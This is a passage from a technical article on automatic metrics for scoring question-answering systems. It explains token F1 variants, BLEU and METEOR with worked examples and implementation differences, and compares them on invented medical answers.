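Several researchers have changed what F1 counts. *KPQA* (2020) uses a classifier based on BERT, which reads the question and the answer and predicts which words answer the question. Those words count for more in precision and recall. Suppose the reference is "Sweden", and the classifier gives "Sweden" a weight of 0.9 and the words "country" and "is" 0.05 each. Then "The country is Sweden" has a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95. Weighting reduces the penalty for extra words, but it does little for a wrong date, because the day, the month and the year are all key words. Other variants accept synonyms,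 including medical ones, as matches.

*DROP* (2019), a reading test that involves arithmetic, sets F1 to 0 if the numbers in the candidate and the reference do not match, even if the two share other words. Under this rule, a date one day off would score 0 instead of 0.67. The rule would not help with "Laurel" for "Lauren", or with "tip A" for "tip B".

Counting whole units instead of tokens is stricter. *DeformAr* (2025) explains the difference for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in text. In "Apple acquired the London office", the correct entities are "Apple" and "London office". If a system marks "Apple" and "London", it has labelled four of the five tokens correctly. But only one of its two entities is right, so entity-level precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

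*ListQA* applies the same idea to answers that are lists. Overlap across the whole text does not show which items are right or invented, and an LLM judge given the whole list at once tends to accept it if most items look plausible. The benchmark's script therefore splits both lists into items and pairs them one to one to maximize word overlap. An LLM judge then marks each pair as correct or incorrect, and unpaired items in the candidate count as incorrect. The F1 formula stays the same, with items in place of tokens. If the reference has three songs and the model lists four, of which two are right, F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or 0.57. Word overlap only determines which items the judge compares, so "NE Patriots" can get full credit for "New England Patriots".

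## BLEU

Like token F1, BLEU gives partial credit for shared words, but it also rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference. It lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference instead of measuring recall.

### The formula

BLEU starts from n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Papineni and colleagues show that plain precision is easy to cheat. With the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", the candidate "the the the the the the the" gets a precision of 7/7 because every token occurs in a reference. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so only two of the seven tokens count and the precision is 2/7.

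BLEU-4 computes clipped precision for n-grams of one, two, three and four tokens (p1 to p4) and takes their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product. Papineni and colleagues observed that precision falls roughly exponentially as n-grams get longer, and the geometric mean accounts for this. They chose a maximum length of four because it agreed best with their English-speaking judges, although maximums of three and five did about as well.

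Precision alone does not penalize a candidate for being too short. Against three references of 16 to 18 words, the candidate "of the" has perfect precision for single tokens and for 2-grams. Recall would be low for such a candidate, but Papineni and colleagues rejected recall because a good translation uses only one of several possible wordings. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", then "I always invariably perpetually do" has higher recall than "I always do" but is a worse translation.

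They used a brevity penalty instead. If c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference closest to it in length, the penalty is

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

For "of the", c is 2 and r is 16, so BP is exp(−7), or about 0.001. The complete formula is

BLEU-4 = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BLEU-1 is simply BP × p1.

BLEU pools c and r over the whole test set, just as it pools the n-gram counts, so differences in length can cancel out. If a system gives ten tokens where the reference has two, and two where the reference has ten, c and r are both 12 and there is no penalty. Papineni and colleagues chose this because a separate penalty for each sentence would harshly punish small length deviations in short sentences.

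### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "the first planet had robots that fueled the ship" (nine tokens) and the candidate is "robots on the planet refueled the ship" (seven tokens). The two mean nearly the same thing.

| n-gram length | Matches | Candidate n-grams | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 (robots, the, planet, the, ship) | 7 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 (the ship) | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
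| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 9/7), or 0.75. BLEU-1 is 0.75 × 0.71, or 0.54. BLEU-4 is 0 despite the five matching words and the matching 2-gram, because it multiplies the n-gram precisions and at least one of them is 0.

A wrong answer can get a high BLEU score if it copies most of the reference's wording. In *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the example of "The radiation of wireless routers has an impact on people" and the same sentence with "no" in place of "an". With one as the reference and the other as the candidate, the 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, so BLEU-4 is 0.66 even though the two answers have opposite meanings.

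### Why short answers score badly

A two-word answer contains no 3-grams or 4-grams. If the reference and the system's answer are both "Seljuk Turks", p1 and p2 are 1, but p3 and p4 are 0 divided by 0. BLEU-4 is then undefined, and the score depends on how the implementation handles this case.

Pooling over a test set helps only if enough answers are long. Answers of up to three tokens add nothing to the 4-gram counts, so p4 depends entirely on longer answers. Suppose a system gets nine one-word answers right and gives one five-word answer that shares no 4-gram with its reference. Then p4 is 0 out of 2, and the unsmoothed BLEU-4 for all ten questions is 0. Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean is harsh when a precision is zero, but expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. That assumption is safe for translated news stories but much less safe for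 NarrativeQA, whose answers average under five tokens.

BLEU-1 avoids the missing n-grams but keeps the brevity penalty, which is steep for short texts. With "movement of the monsoon trough" as the reference, the candidate "monsoon trough" has a precision of 1 and a penalty of exp(1 − 5/2), so BLEU-1 is 0.22. Token F1 is 0.67. If the two strings trade places, BLEU-1 is 0.40, so on this pair leaving three words out costs more than adding them. (All five words count here, because the only clean-up in the original BLEU is to ignore capital letters.)

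In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) tested which parts of the formula help when scoring single translated sentences. Shorter n-grams worked better than longer ones, and the best variant used only single tokens and measured recall.

### Smoothing and effective order

Smoothing replaces zero counts with small positive numbers so that one missing n-gram length does not wipe out the score. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven methods. Three of the simplest are:

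- Method 1 replaces a match count of 0 with a small constant, such as 0.1.
- Method 2 adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every n-gram length above 1.
- Method 3 replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on.

For the robots answer, smoothing method 1 changes p3 and p4 to 0.1/5 and 0.1/4, which gives a BLEU-4 of 0.07. Method 2 gives 0.22 and method 3 gives 0.12. In Chen and Cherry's tests, all seven methods improved agreement with human rankings of single translations. For translations into English, the rank correlation rose from 0.165 without smoothing to between 0.224 and 0.236, which is still weak. These tests used translated sentences, so they do not show which method suits two-word answers.

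Smoothing is meant for n-grams that fail to match. When the candidate is too short to contain n-grams of a given length, it is better to use the effective order, which means computing BLEU only up to the longest n-gram the candidate contains. A two-word answer is then scored with BLEU-2 and a one-word answer with BLEU-1.

Two widely used Python packages differ in how they score text too short to contain n-grams of every length. Lee, Li and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, which implements BLEU for the language processing toolkit NLTK, sets the total to 1 when there are no n-grams to count, so a missing 3-gram counts as a failed match. sacreBLEU's *bleu.py* stops computing precisions at that length, but by default it still takes the fourth root and treats the missing precisions as zeros. According to a comment in the code, a corpus of short sentences can therefore get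 no credit, and the fix, effective order, is off by default.

The table shows what the two programs return according to their code. "Gravity" and "Seljuk Turks" are identical to their references. sacreBLEU reports scores from 0 to 100, so its scores are divided by 100 here to put them on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Setting | "gravity" | "Seljuk Turks" | Robots answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLTK, default (no smoothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
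| NLTK, method 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| NLTK, method 2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| NLTK, method 3 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| NLTK, reweighting for short answers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| sacreBLEU, default (method 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| sacreBLEU, effective order | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |

A perfect one-word answer can thus score anywhere from 0 to 1. It scores 0 under the defaults of both NLTK and sacreBLEU, and sacreBLEU's default gives the imperfect robots answer a higher score. The two programs can also give different scores under the same smoothing method. With method 2, sacreBLEU gives the wrong answer "Seljuk Mongols" 0.71 against the reference "Seljuk Turks", the same score NLTK gives the correct answer.

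### Why a bare "BLEU" figure is ambiguous

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) describes BLEU as a family of metrics with settings that papers often leave out. Post scored the same translations with several common ways of splitting the text into tokens. The results differed by about 1 point out of 100 on average and by up to 1.8 points, more than many papers report as an improvement. The number of references had a larger effect, with one English-to-Finnish system scoring 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

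The effect on a single short text can be far larger. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) examines systems that write comments for computer code, another task with short outputs. In one of its examples, a change in tokenisation alone moved the score by more than 15 points under one BLEU variant and by nearly 40 under another. Research groups in that field had used several variants under the same name, some scoring each sentence separately and others pooling the counts across sentences.

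Papineni and colleagues ignored capitalization, but sacreBLEU is case-sensitive by default, so "Gravity" scores 0 against "gravity" even with effective order switched on.

Some researchers compute BLEU for each answer and average the scores, instead of pooling the n-gram counts across all answers. On a two-sentence example in NLTK's documentation, pooling gives 0.592 and averaging gives 0.622. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, found that averaged scores agree better with human judgments of translation.

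Scores can also differ between versions of the same package. Older versions of NLTK skipped any precision that was zero, as users complained in the GitHub thread *A weird edge case for bleu scoring*. Under that rule, the robots answer would score 0.44. If the system had written "fueled", as in the reference, instead of "refueled", the answer would have gained a matching 3-gram, but its score would have dropped to 0.37. The developers have since fixed this, but papers that used an old version may contain inflated scores.

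Post's remedy was sacreBLEU, which handles tokenisation internally and prints a line of settings with each score. The documentation's example, for a translation system, lists one reference, mixed case, effective order off, the standard tokeniser, method 3 smoothing and the version number. Anyone who publishes a BLEU score for answers can copy this line into the paper. The practice has spread slowly even in translation. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers often left the line out and compared scores computed with different tokenisation.

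### An adaptation for yes-no and entity questions

Yang and colleagues tried to improve BLEU and ROUGE-L for DuReader, Baidu's Chinese reading-comprehension dataset. They focused on yes-no questions and on entity questions, whose answers are names, numbers or lists of these. The two types make up 36.2% of DuReader's questions, and one wrong word can reverse or ruin the answer.

One adaptation of BLEU for question answering adds a bonus to both the number of matches and the total in each n-gram precision. For a yes-no question, the system has to label its answer "Yes", "No" or "Depends". The bonus is the number of n-grams that the answer shares with references that have the same label, multiplied by a weight. For example, the question "Is skipping rope an aerobic exercise?" has one reference labelled "Yes" and one labelled "Depends". A system that answered "Yes" matched four of its six 2-grams,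 three of them in the "Yes" reference. With a weight of 1, its 2-gram precision rises from 4/6, or 0.67, to 7/9, or 0.78. For an entity question, the bonus counts the answer's n-grams that occur in a list of correct entities.

The bonus can only raise a score. An answer with the wrong label keeps its original score, so the answer that denied any effect of router radiation would still get 0.66. The adaptation would widen the gap between that answer and correct ones only if the correct ones scored below 1 before the bonus. The entity list is also imprecise. For the question of how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China, it includes "221 BC" as well as "ten years", so a system earns a bonus for a date that doesn't answer the question.

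To test the adaptation, Yang and colleagues sampled 500 questions (201 yes-no, 201 entity and 98 requiring a description) and took five systems' answers to them from a 2018 competition. Two annotators rated all 2,500 answers from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.89. The table gives the correlation between each metric and the average human rating, for single answers and for whole systems, with each system scored on random samples of 30 questions.

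| Metric | Single answers | System scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.450 | 0.681 |
| Adapted BLEU-4 | 0.481 | 0.646 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.504 | 0.760 |
| Adapted ROUGE-L | 0.570 | 0.792 |

The adaptation improved ROUGE-L on both single answers and system scores. It made BLEU slightly better on single answers but worse on system scores, and the loss came from the yes-no questions. Yang and colleagues suspect this happened because BLEU pools counts, but they did not test it. The original ROUGE-L beat the adapted BLEU on both single answers and system scores, so for DuReader the choice of metric mattered more than the adaptation.

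### BLEU for answers in 2025 and 2026

Reiter concluded in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) that the evidence did not support using BLEU outside translation. Researchers still use it to score answers, mostly alongside other measures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports BLEU for 737 free-text questions put to 15 models, but relies mainly on RAGAS, a set of measures that use a language model. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5's judgment as the main score and BLEU as a supplement. *MemPrivacy* (2026), on AI agents that remember personal information, averages BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 over questions, so its figures are not comparable with scores that pool n-gram counts across questions.

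BLEU counts toward the official ranking in ArchEHR-QA, a competition to answer patients' questions from their health records. In 2025, 29 teams entered (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, 2025). The 2026 edition limited answers to 75 words (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026), and the overall score was the plain average of BLEU and five other metrics (*HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026).

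BLEU has little influence on that average because BLEU scores are low. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports a BLEU of 9.4 out of 100 for the fourth-placed team. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports 6.12 on BLEU and 57.24 on SARI, a metric for text simplification. Doubling that BLEU score would have raised the team's overall score by only one point, from 31.9 to 32.9.

BLEU is the standard metric for FeTaQA, a dataset of questions about tables with a single reference per question. *From Table to Cell* (2026) gave 185 FeTaQA answers to an LLM judge, which accepted 125 of them, and 81 of those had a BLEU below 0.05. The answers had not yet gone through a step that rewords them, so this is the worst case for BLEU. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that on other table datasets with short reference answers, ROUGE followed accuracy fairly closely but BLEU did not. *The Hitchhiker's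 Guide to Agentic AI* recommends BLEU only when there are several diverse references and good answers vary little in wording, which would rule it out for FeTaQA.

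## METEOR

Unlike BLEU, METEOR matches only single words and handles word order separately, so a short answer does not score zero for lacking 3-grams and 4-grams. But its formula still gives a perfect one-word answer only 0.5.

### Aligning the words

METEOR first pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference. A word can belong to only one pair. The pairing runs in three stages, and each stage considers only the words that earlier stages left unpaired:

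1. Identical words. "Computers" pairs with "computers" but not with "computer".
2. Words with the same stem. The Porter stemmer, a program that strips English endings by rule, turns both "computers" and "computer" into "comput", so they now match.
3. Synonyms. Two words match if WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms, lists them in the same set.

The words can often be paired in more than one way. METEOR chooses the alignment with the most pairs and, if there is a tie, the one with the fewest crossings. If one text is written above the other and a line joins the two words of each pair, a crossing is a place where two lines intersect.

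Banerjee and Lavie give the example of the candidate "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". "The" occurs twice in each. Pairing the first "the" with the first and the second with the second gives no crossings, while swapping them gives seven, so METEOR uses the first alignment.

### From alignment to score

Precision P and recall R work as they do in token F1, except that a word counts as shared if it has a partner. METEOR combines them in a harmonic mean that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

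Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Next comes word order. METEOR groups the matched words into as few chunks as possible. A chunk is a run of matched words that are next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. The more scattered the matches, the more chunks there are and the larger the penalty:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

In the example, all six candidate words match a word in the reference, so P is 1 and R is 6/7, or 0.86. Fmean is 8.57 / 9.86, or 0.87. The missing "then" splits the matches into two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience". The penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or 0.02, and the score is 0.85.

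If the two sentences trade places, so that the candidate has one word too many instead of one too few, the score rises to 0.97. METEOR therefore penalizes extra words in an answer less than missing ones. The system from the first section that copies a 100-token paragraph containing the four reference tokens gets a token F1 of 0.08, but a METEOR score of 0.29 if the four tokens appear together.

The penalty catches some errors that token F1 misses. "From London to Paris" has a perfect F1 against "from Paris to London", but its four matching words form four separate chunks, so METEOR halves the score to 0.5.

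### Why a perfect one-word answer scores 0.5

When the candidate and the reference are identical, P, R and Fmean are all 1 and there is one chunk. For an answer of n words, the score is therefore

1 − 0.5 / n³

METEOR applies its full penalty to a one-word answer that matches the reference exactly, because one match in one chunk gives the same ratio of chunks to matches as completely scattered matches. An exact match scores 0.5 if it is one word long, 0.94 if it is two and 0.98 if it is three. This hardly matters for translated sentences, but in question answering many correct answers are one word long.

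METEOR can also score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. If the reference is "2 June 1943", the wrong answer "3 June 1943" has two matches in one chunk and scores 0.625. The correct answer "Gravity" scores only 0.5 against the reference "gravity".

How much METEOR's fragmentation penalty affects a system's total score depends on how the results are combined. Suppose a system answers ten questions perfectly, nine with one word and one with ten words. The average of the ten scores is 0.55. Banerjee and Lavie instead pool the counts over the test set, which gives 19 matches in 10 chunks and a score of 0.93.

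Programs that compute METEOR differ in how they score identical strings. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score* implements the 2005 formula for the toolkit NLTK, with no exception for identical strings. In the tests in NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor*, the expected score for a six-word sentence compared with itself is about 0.998, which matches the formula. By the same formula, a one-word answer identical to its reference gets 0.5. NLTK's module has no function for pooling results across a test set, so anyone who uses it for one has to average the individual scores.

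METEOR's developers fixed the problem in their own program in December 2006. The Perl code by Banerjee, Lavie and Agarwal (2004) now sets the penalty to 0 if every word in the answer and the reference is matched and the matches form a single chunk. A comment describes this as a check for identical strings, but the code only counts matches, so an answer that differs from the reference by a word ending, or by a synonym if synonym matching is on, also scores 1.

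Denkowski's *Meteor 1.5* documents the settings of the later Java program but does not mention identical strings. Without an exception for them, a perfect one-word answer would score 0.40 under the English settings, and a perfect ten-word answer would score 0.62. Such low scores for perfect answers would be hard to overlook, so the Java program very likely keeps the exception. Scoring a one-word answer against itself shows whether any given package has it.

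### What synonym matching can and cannot do

Synonym matching is the main reason to expect METEOR to do better than token F1 on free-text answers. It sometimes works well in medicine. WordNet correctly lists "fever" and "pyrexia" as synonyms, so when the reference is "fever", METEOR gives "pyrexia" the same score as "fever". Exact match and token F1 would both give "pyrexia" 0.

METEOR does not work out which sense of a word the text uses, so two words match if any sense of one shares a synonym set with any sense of the other. Banerjee and Lavie call this "a poor-man's synonymy detection algorithm".

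METEOR's synonym matching can go wrong with a word like "stomach". One of its senses in WordNet is the organ, and another is the belly, which shares a synonym set with "abdomen". "Cancer of the abdomen" therefore matches "cancer of the stomach" on all four words and scores 0.99, the same as a perfect answer of that length. But a tumour in the abdomen could be in the liver, bowel or pancreas, and the treatment would be different.

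Stemming makes similar mistakes. The Porter stemmer reduces both "general" and "generic" to "gener", so "generic anaesthetic" matches "general anaesthetic" completely.

METEOR also misses many synonyms. The 2005 version matches only single words, so "high blood pressure" gets no credit against "hypertension", although WordNet lists them as synonyms. NLTK's code skips every synonym of more than one word.

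WordNet is a general dictionary, and the version that NLTK uses by default dates from 2006. It does not include semaglutide, a diabetes drug approved in 2017, so METEOR cannot match "semaglutide" with the brand name "Ozempic". METEOR does not use medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, which are built for this kind of term.

NLTK also misses some synonyms because its second stage replaces the words that are still unmatched with their stems, and it then looks up those stems in WordNet instead of the original words. "Surgery" and "operation" share a WordNet synonym set, but NLTK looks up "surgeri" and "oper", which WordNet does not contain. Synonyms that the stemmer leaves unchanged can still match.

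### How much each part helped in 2005

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on 664 sentences machine-translated into English from Arabic and 920 from Chinese. Two judges rated each translation from 1 to 5 for adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps) and for fluency. The table shows how METEOR's scores for single sentences correlate with their average ratings, with different matching stages switched on.

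| Stages | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Identical words only | 0.312 | 0.293 |
| Plus Porter stems | 0.329 | 0.318 |
| Plus WordNet synonyms | 0.347 | 0.331 |

Each stage helped a little, but even the full metric agreed only weakly with the judges on single sentences, partly because the judges disagreed with each other. When Banerjee and Lavie used ratings that another group had adjusted for differences between judges, the correlation on the Arabic data rose from 0.347 to 0.403.

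Banerjee and Lavie also tested the parts of the formula separately. On the Arabic data, the correlation with human judgments was 0.287 for precision alone, 0.334 for recall alone, and 0.340 for Fmean. Adding the chunk penalty, which halves the score of a perfect one-word answer, raised the correlation by only 0.007 on the Arabic data and 0.004 on the Chinese data.

Agreement was much higher for whole systems than for single sentences. Over the seven Chinese systems, METEOR's correlation with the judges was 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU. Recall alone reached 0.941, so most of the advantage over BLEU came from measuring recall, not from synonyms or chunks. But seven systems are few, and all of these figures come from translation systems of 2003. They show that the stages helped with translated sentences of that time. Later studies have tested METEOR directly on answers.

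### What later versions changed

Banerjee and Lavie had chosen the numbers in the formula by hand after some experiments. The general form has three adjustable settings:

Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)

Penalty = γ × (chunks / matches)^β

The 2005 version corresponds to α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. *Meteor* (Lavie and Agarwal, 2007) searched for the values that made scores agree best with human ratings and arrived at about 0.81, 0.83 and 0.28 for English. On test data, the correlation with the sum of adequacy and fluency ratings rose from 0.570 to 0.578, a small but statistically significant gain.

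According to Agarwal, Banerjee and Lavie (2007), in *The METEOR MT Evaluation System, Version 0.6*, that year's release matched only identical words and stems by default. Users who wanted synonym matching had to install WordNet and switch it on, so a METEOR score from that period may not include it.

*Meteor 1.3* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) differs more from the original. For English, it counts an identical word as 1, a synonym as 0.8, and a shared stem or a paraphrase as 0.6. It also gives content words three times the weight of function words, which are very common words such as "the" and "is". With these weights, "cancer of the abdomen" still has a precision and recall of 0.925 against "cancer of the stomach".

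METEOR can match paraphrases of one or more words by looking them up in a table, so "high blood pressure" can match "hypertension" if the table lists the pair. The English table has 5.27 million pairs. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes how a program extracts such pairs from translated texts. If two English phrases translate the same foreign phrase, the program treats them as possible paraphrases, estimates the probability that they are, and drops the pair if the probability is below 0.01. The method needs no dictionary, but ambiguous foreign words can cause errors. Spanish "muñeca" means both "wrist" and "doll", so a table built from Spanish texts could pair those two words.

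When several alignments cover equally many words, METEOR 1.3 chooses the one with the fewest chunks, whereas the 2005 version chose the one with the fewest crossings. These rules can pick different alignments, as in an NLTK test with the candidate "on the mat sat the cat" and the reference "the cat sat on the mat". The alignment with the fewest crossings has 8 but breaks the sentence into six chunks, and NLTK gives it 0.5. Another alignment has 11 crossings but only three chunks, because it keeps "on the mat" and "the cat" together, and the 2005 formula would give it 0.94.

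The English settings in version 1.3 are α = 0.85, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, and version 1.5, from 2014, still uses them by default. With β at 0.2, even a few breaks in the matched text bring a heavy penalty. When the reference is "Sweden", NLTK gives the answer "The country is Sweden" 0.38 and the answer "Sweden" 0.5. Under the version 1.5 settings, the full sentence has an Fmean of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.6, so it scores 0.32. If the Java program does give identical strings a 1, answering in a full sentence lowers a correct answer's score by about two thirds.

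These settings come from human rankings of competing translations. METEOR 1.5 also includes English settings tuned to adequacy ratings, which seem closer to what an evaluator of answers wants. They have a milder penalty, but they are also based on translations.

In 2014, Denkowski and Lavie found that METEOR agreed with human rankings of English translations more closely than BLEU did. METEOR's Kendall's τ was 0.214 and BLEU's was 0.124, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The same paper introduced a version of METEOR for any language, with one set of settings based on more than 100,000 human comparisons. Synonym matching still exists only for English, so a METEOR score for French or Arabic answers relies on stems, paraphrases or both.

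### The same text, different packages

METEOR's developers wrote their program in Java, but most researchers work in Python. Some Python packages run the Java program. Chen and Sivanath (2019), for example, call version 1.5 with its English defaults. Other packages reimplement the metric. Hugging Face's METEOR function calls NLTK's code with the metric's 2005 settings.

*Meh-Tricks* (cluebbers, 2024), a student project at the University of Göttingen, measured how much the choice of package matters. It took about 13,000 news articles, used the first three sentences of each as its summary, and scored the same summaries against the same human-written ones with several packages.

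| Package | METEOR |
|---|---|
| language-evaluation | 0.167 |
| GenerationEval | 0.217 |
| pycocoevalcap | 0.218 |
| nlg-eval, SummEval | 0.221 |
| VizSeq | 0.332 |
| NLTK, Hugging Face | 0.382 |

The scores from NLTK and Hugging Face are about 16 points out of 100 above those of most wrappers. (The project's write-up says 10 points, which does not fit its own results.)

The penalty probably explains much of the gap. In a sample run in Denkowski's manual, the ratio of chunks to matches is 0.44. Version 1.5 gives a penalty of 0.51 and a final score of 0.32. With the 2005 penalty formula and the same Fmean, the penalty would be 0.04 and the score 0.63.

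NLTK also departs from the 2005 paper in a way that lowers some scores. Its documentation describes choosing the alignment with the fewest crossings, but the code pairs each word with the last free match in the reference. If the reference is "the president of the Senate" and the candidate is "the president", NLTK pairs "the" with the second "the" and counts two chunks instead of one. This gives a score of 0.21, compared with 0.40 under the paper's rule. An earlier version of NLTK could return scores above 1.

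Papers rarely give enough detail to identify which METEOR formula they used. cluebbers searched a collection of language-processing papers up to September 2022 and found 1,613 that mention METEOR, though a few may refer to meteors rather than the metric. Only 34% named a software package, and the search found none that listed the settings. Of the packages named, about 60% were wrappers for the Java program and 40% were NLTK or related packages. NLTK users also tend to cite the paper on version 1.5, although NLTK's code lacks that version's paraphrases and word weights. The citation is therefore not enough to identify the formula, and a METEOR score should be reported with the package's name and version.

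## The same answers scored by all four metrics

Scoring the same answers with every metric shows where they disagree and why. The examples below are invented medical answers, scored by hand with these settings:

- SQuAD-style clean-up comes before every metric. BLEU and METEOR programs normally keep articles, which would change some scores slightly.
- Each question has one reference.
- BLEU is unsmoothed, and an n-gram length that the candidate is too short to contain counts as a precision of 0.
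- METEOR follows the 2005 formula, without the later exception for identical strings.

| Reference | Candidate | Correct? | EM | F1 | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metoprolol 25 mg twice daily | metoprolol 50 mg twice daily | no | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 |
| metoprolol 25 mg twice daily | metformin 25 mg twice daily | no | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| metoprolol 25 mg twice daily | 25 mg of metoprolol two times a day | yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.49 |
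| metoprolol 25 mg twice daily | The patient should take metoprolol 25 mg twice daily | yes | 0 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| no evidence of metastasis | evidence of metastasis | no | 0 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| aspirin before warfarin | warfarin before aspirin | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| aspirin | aspirin | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

### The wrong dose and the correct rewording

Metoprolol is a blood pressure drug, and the first candidate doubles its dose. Four of the candidate's five tokens match the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. BLEU-1 is also 0.8, since the two answers are the same length and there is no brevity penalty. BLEU-4 is 0 because both 4-grams in the candidate contain "50". For METEOR, the wrong number splits the matches into two chunks, "metoprolol" and "mg twice daily". The penalty is 0.5 × (2/4)³, about 0.06, and the score is 0.75.

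The rewording "25 mg of metoprolol two times a day" has seven tokens after the clean-up deletes "a". Three of them, "25", "mg" and "metoprolol", match the reference. F1 is 2 × 3 / (7 + 5), or 0.50, and BLEU-1 is 3/7, or 0.43. The only matching 2-gram is "25 mg", and no 3-gram matches, so BLEU-4 is 0. METEOR's stemming and synonym matching add no matches, because "twice" and "two" are not WordNet synonyms and "daily" and "day" have different stems. Its Fmean is 0.58 and its penalty for two chunks among three matches is 0.15, so the score is 0.49.

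The answer with the doubled dose therefore outscores the correct rewording by 0.30 on F1, 0.37 on BLEU-1 and 0.26 on METEOR. Exact match and BLEU-4 give both answers 0. If BLEU-4 is smoothed by replacing each match count of 0 with 0.1, it also scores the doubled dose higher, at 0.29 against 0.08 for the correct rewording.

BLEU-4's score of 0 for the wrong dose also depends on the error's position. Giving the wrong drug, "Metformin" (a diabetes drug), is just as wrong as giving the dose as "50", but the drug name comes first, so the 4-gram "25 mg twice daily" stays intact. BLEU-4 is then 0.67, higher than for the correct full sentence.

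### Five causes of disagreement

The table below shows which kind of error each cause leads to. "OK" means that the score is right for the answer.

| Cause | EM | F1 and BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words around a correct answer | false rejection | false rejection | false rejection | false rejection if the reference is one word |
| Correct answer in other words | false rejection | false rejection | false rejection | false rejection unless stems or synonyms match |
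| One decisive token wrong | OK | false credit | false credit if a 4-gram survives | false credit |
| Word order changed, meaning changed | OK | false credit | usually OK | half credit or more |
| Word order changed, meaning the same | false rejection | OK | false rejection | often half credit |
| Identical one-word answer | OK | OK | false rejection | half credit |

Exact match gives false credit here only when the clean-up makes two different answers identical, as with "2.5 mg" and "25 mg". Its other errors are all false rejections. F1, BLEU-1 and METEOR make both kinds of error.

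#### Extra words

The answer "The patient should take metoprolol 25 mg twice daily" contains the whole reference, but its F1 of 0.77 is lower than the F1 of the answers with the wrong dose or the wrong drug. METEOR handles this case best because it weights recall more heavily than precision, so the three extra words lower its score by only 0.06.

METEOR loses this advantage when the reference is a single word. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) contains human ratings of about 40,000 answers to reading questions. In one example, the question is what feature two doors have, and the reference is "soundproofed". The candidate is a 14-word sentence saying that the doors are heavily soundproofed so that the accused cannot hear what is behind them. Human raters gave it 5 out of 5, but it scored 0.07 on BLEU-1, 0.15 on ROUGE-L and 0.17 on METEOR. The 2005 METEOR formula gives a similarly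 low score, 0.22, because a lone match always gets the full penalty.

#### Rewording

Chen and colleagues trained a metric called LERC on their ratings. LERC reads the passage and the question as well as the two answers. In 37 of the 40 answers on which LERC and BLEU-1 disagreed most, BLEU-1 had scored a paraphrase too low. For example, it gave "thankful" 0 against "grateful". METEOR can match these two words through WordNet, but would still give only 0.5. Because these 40 answers were chosen for their large disagreements, they don't show how common paraphrases are among all answers.

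Exact match also marks correct clinical answers wrong over small differences in wording. *AusClinBench* (2026) uses it to score language models on Australian clinical policy. In 168 of 3,042 pairings of a model with a question, the model was marked wrong both with and without the relevant policy clause. The researchers read the answers for most of these pairings and found that many were correct. One model had written "the entire limb" where the key was "entire_limb", and another had written "only if clinically necessary" for "clinically necessary".

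Token F1 would have given credit to only one of these two answers. "Only if clinically necessary" shares two tokens with its key and gets 0.67. The SQuAD clean-up deletes the underscore in the other key, leaving the single token "entirelimb", so the answer "the entire limb" gets 0 on every metric.

The researchers turned nine such questions into multiple choice and ran every model again. The number of pairs that were wrong both times fell from 107 to 16. Some of that drop may come from the new format, since choosing from a list is easier than wording an answer.

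#### One decisive token

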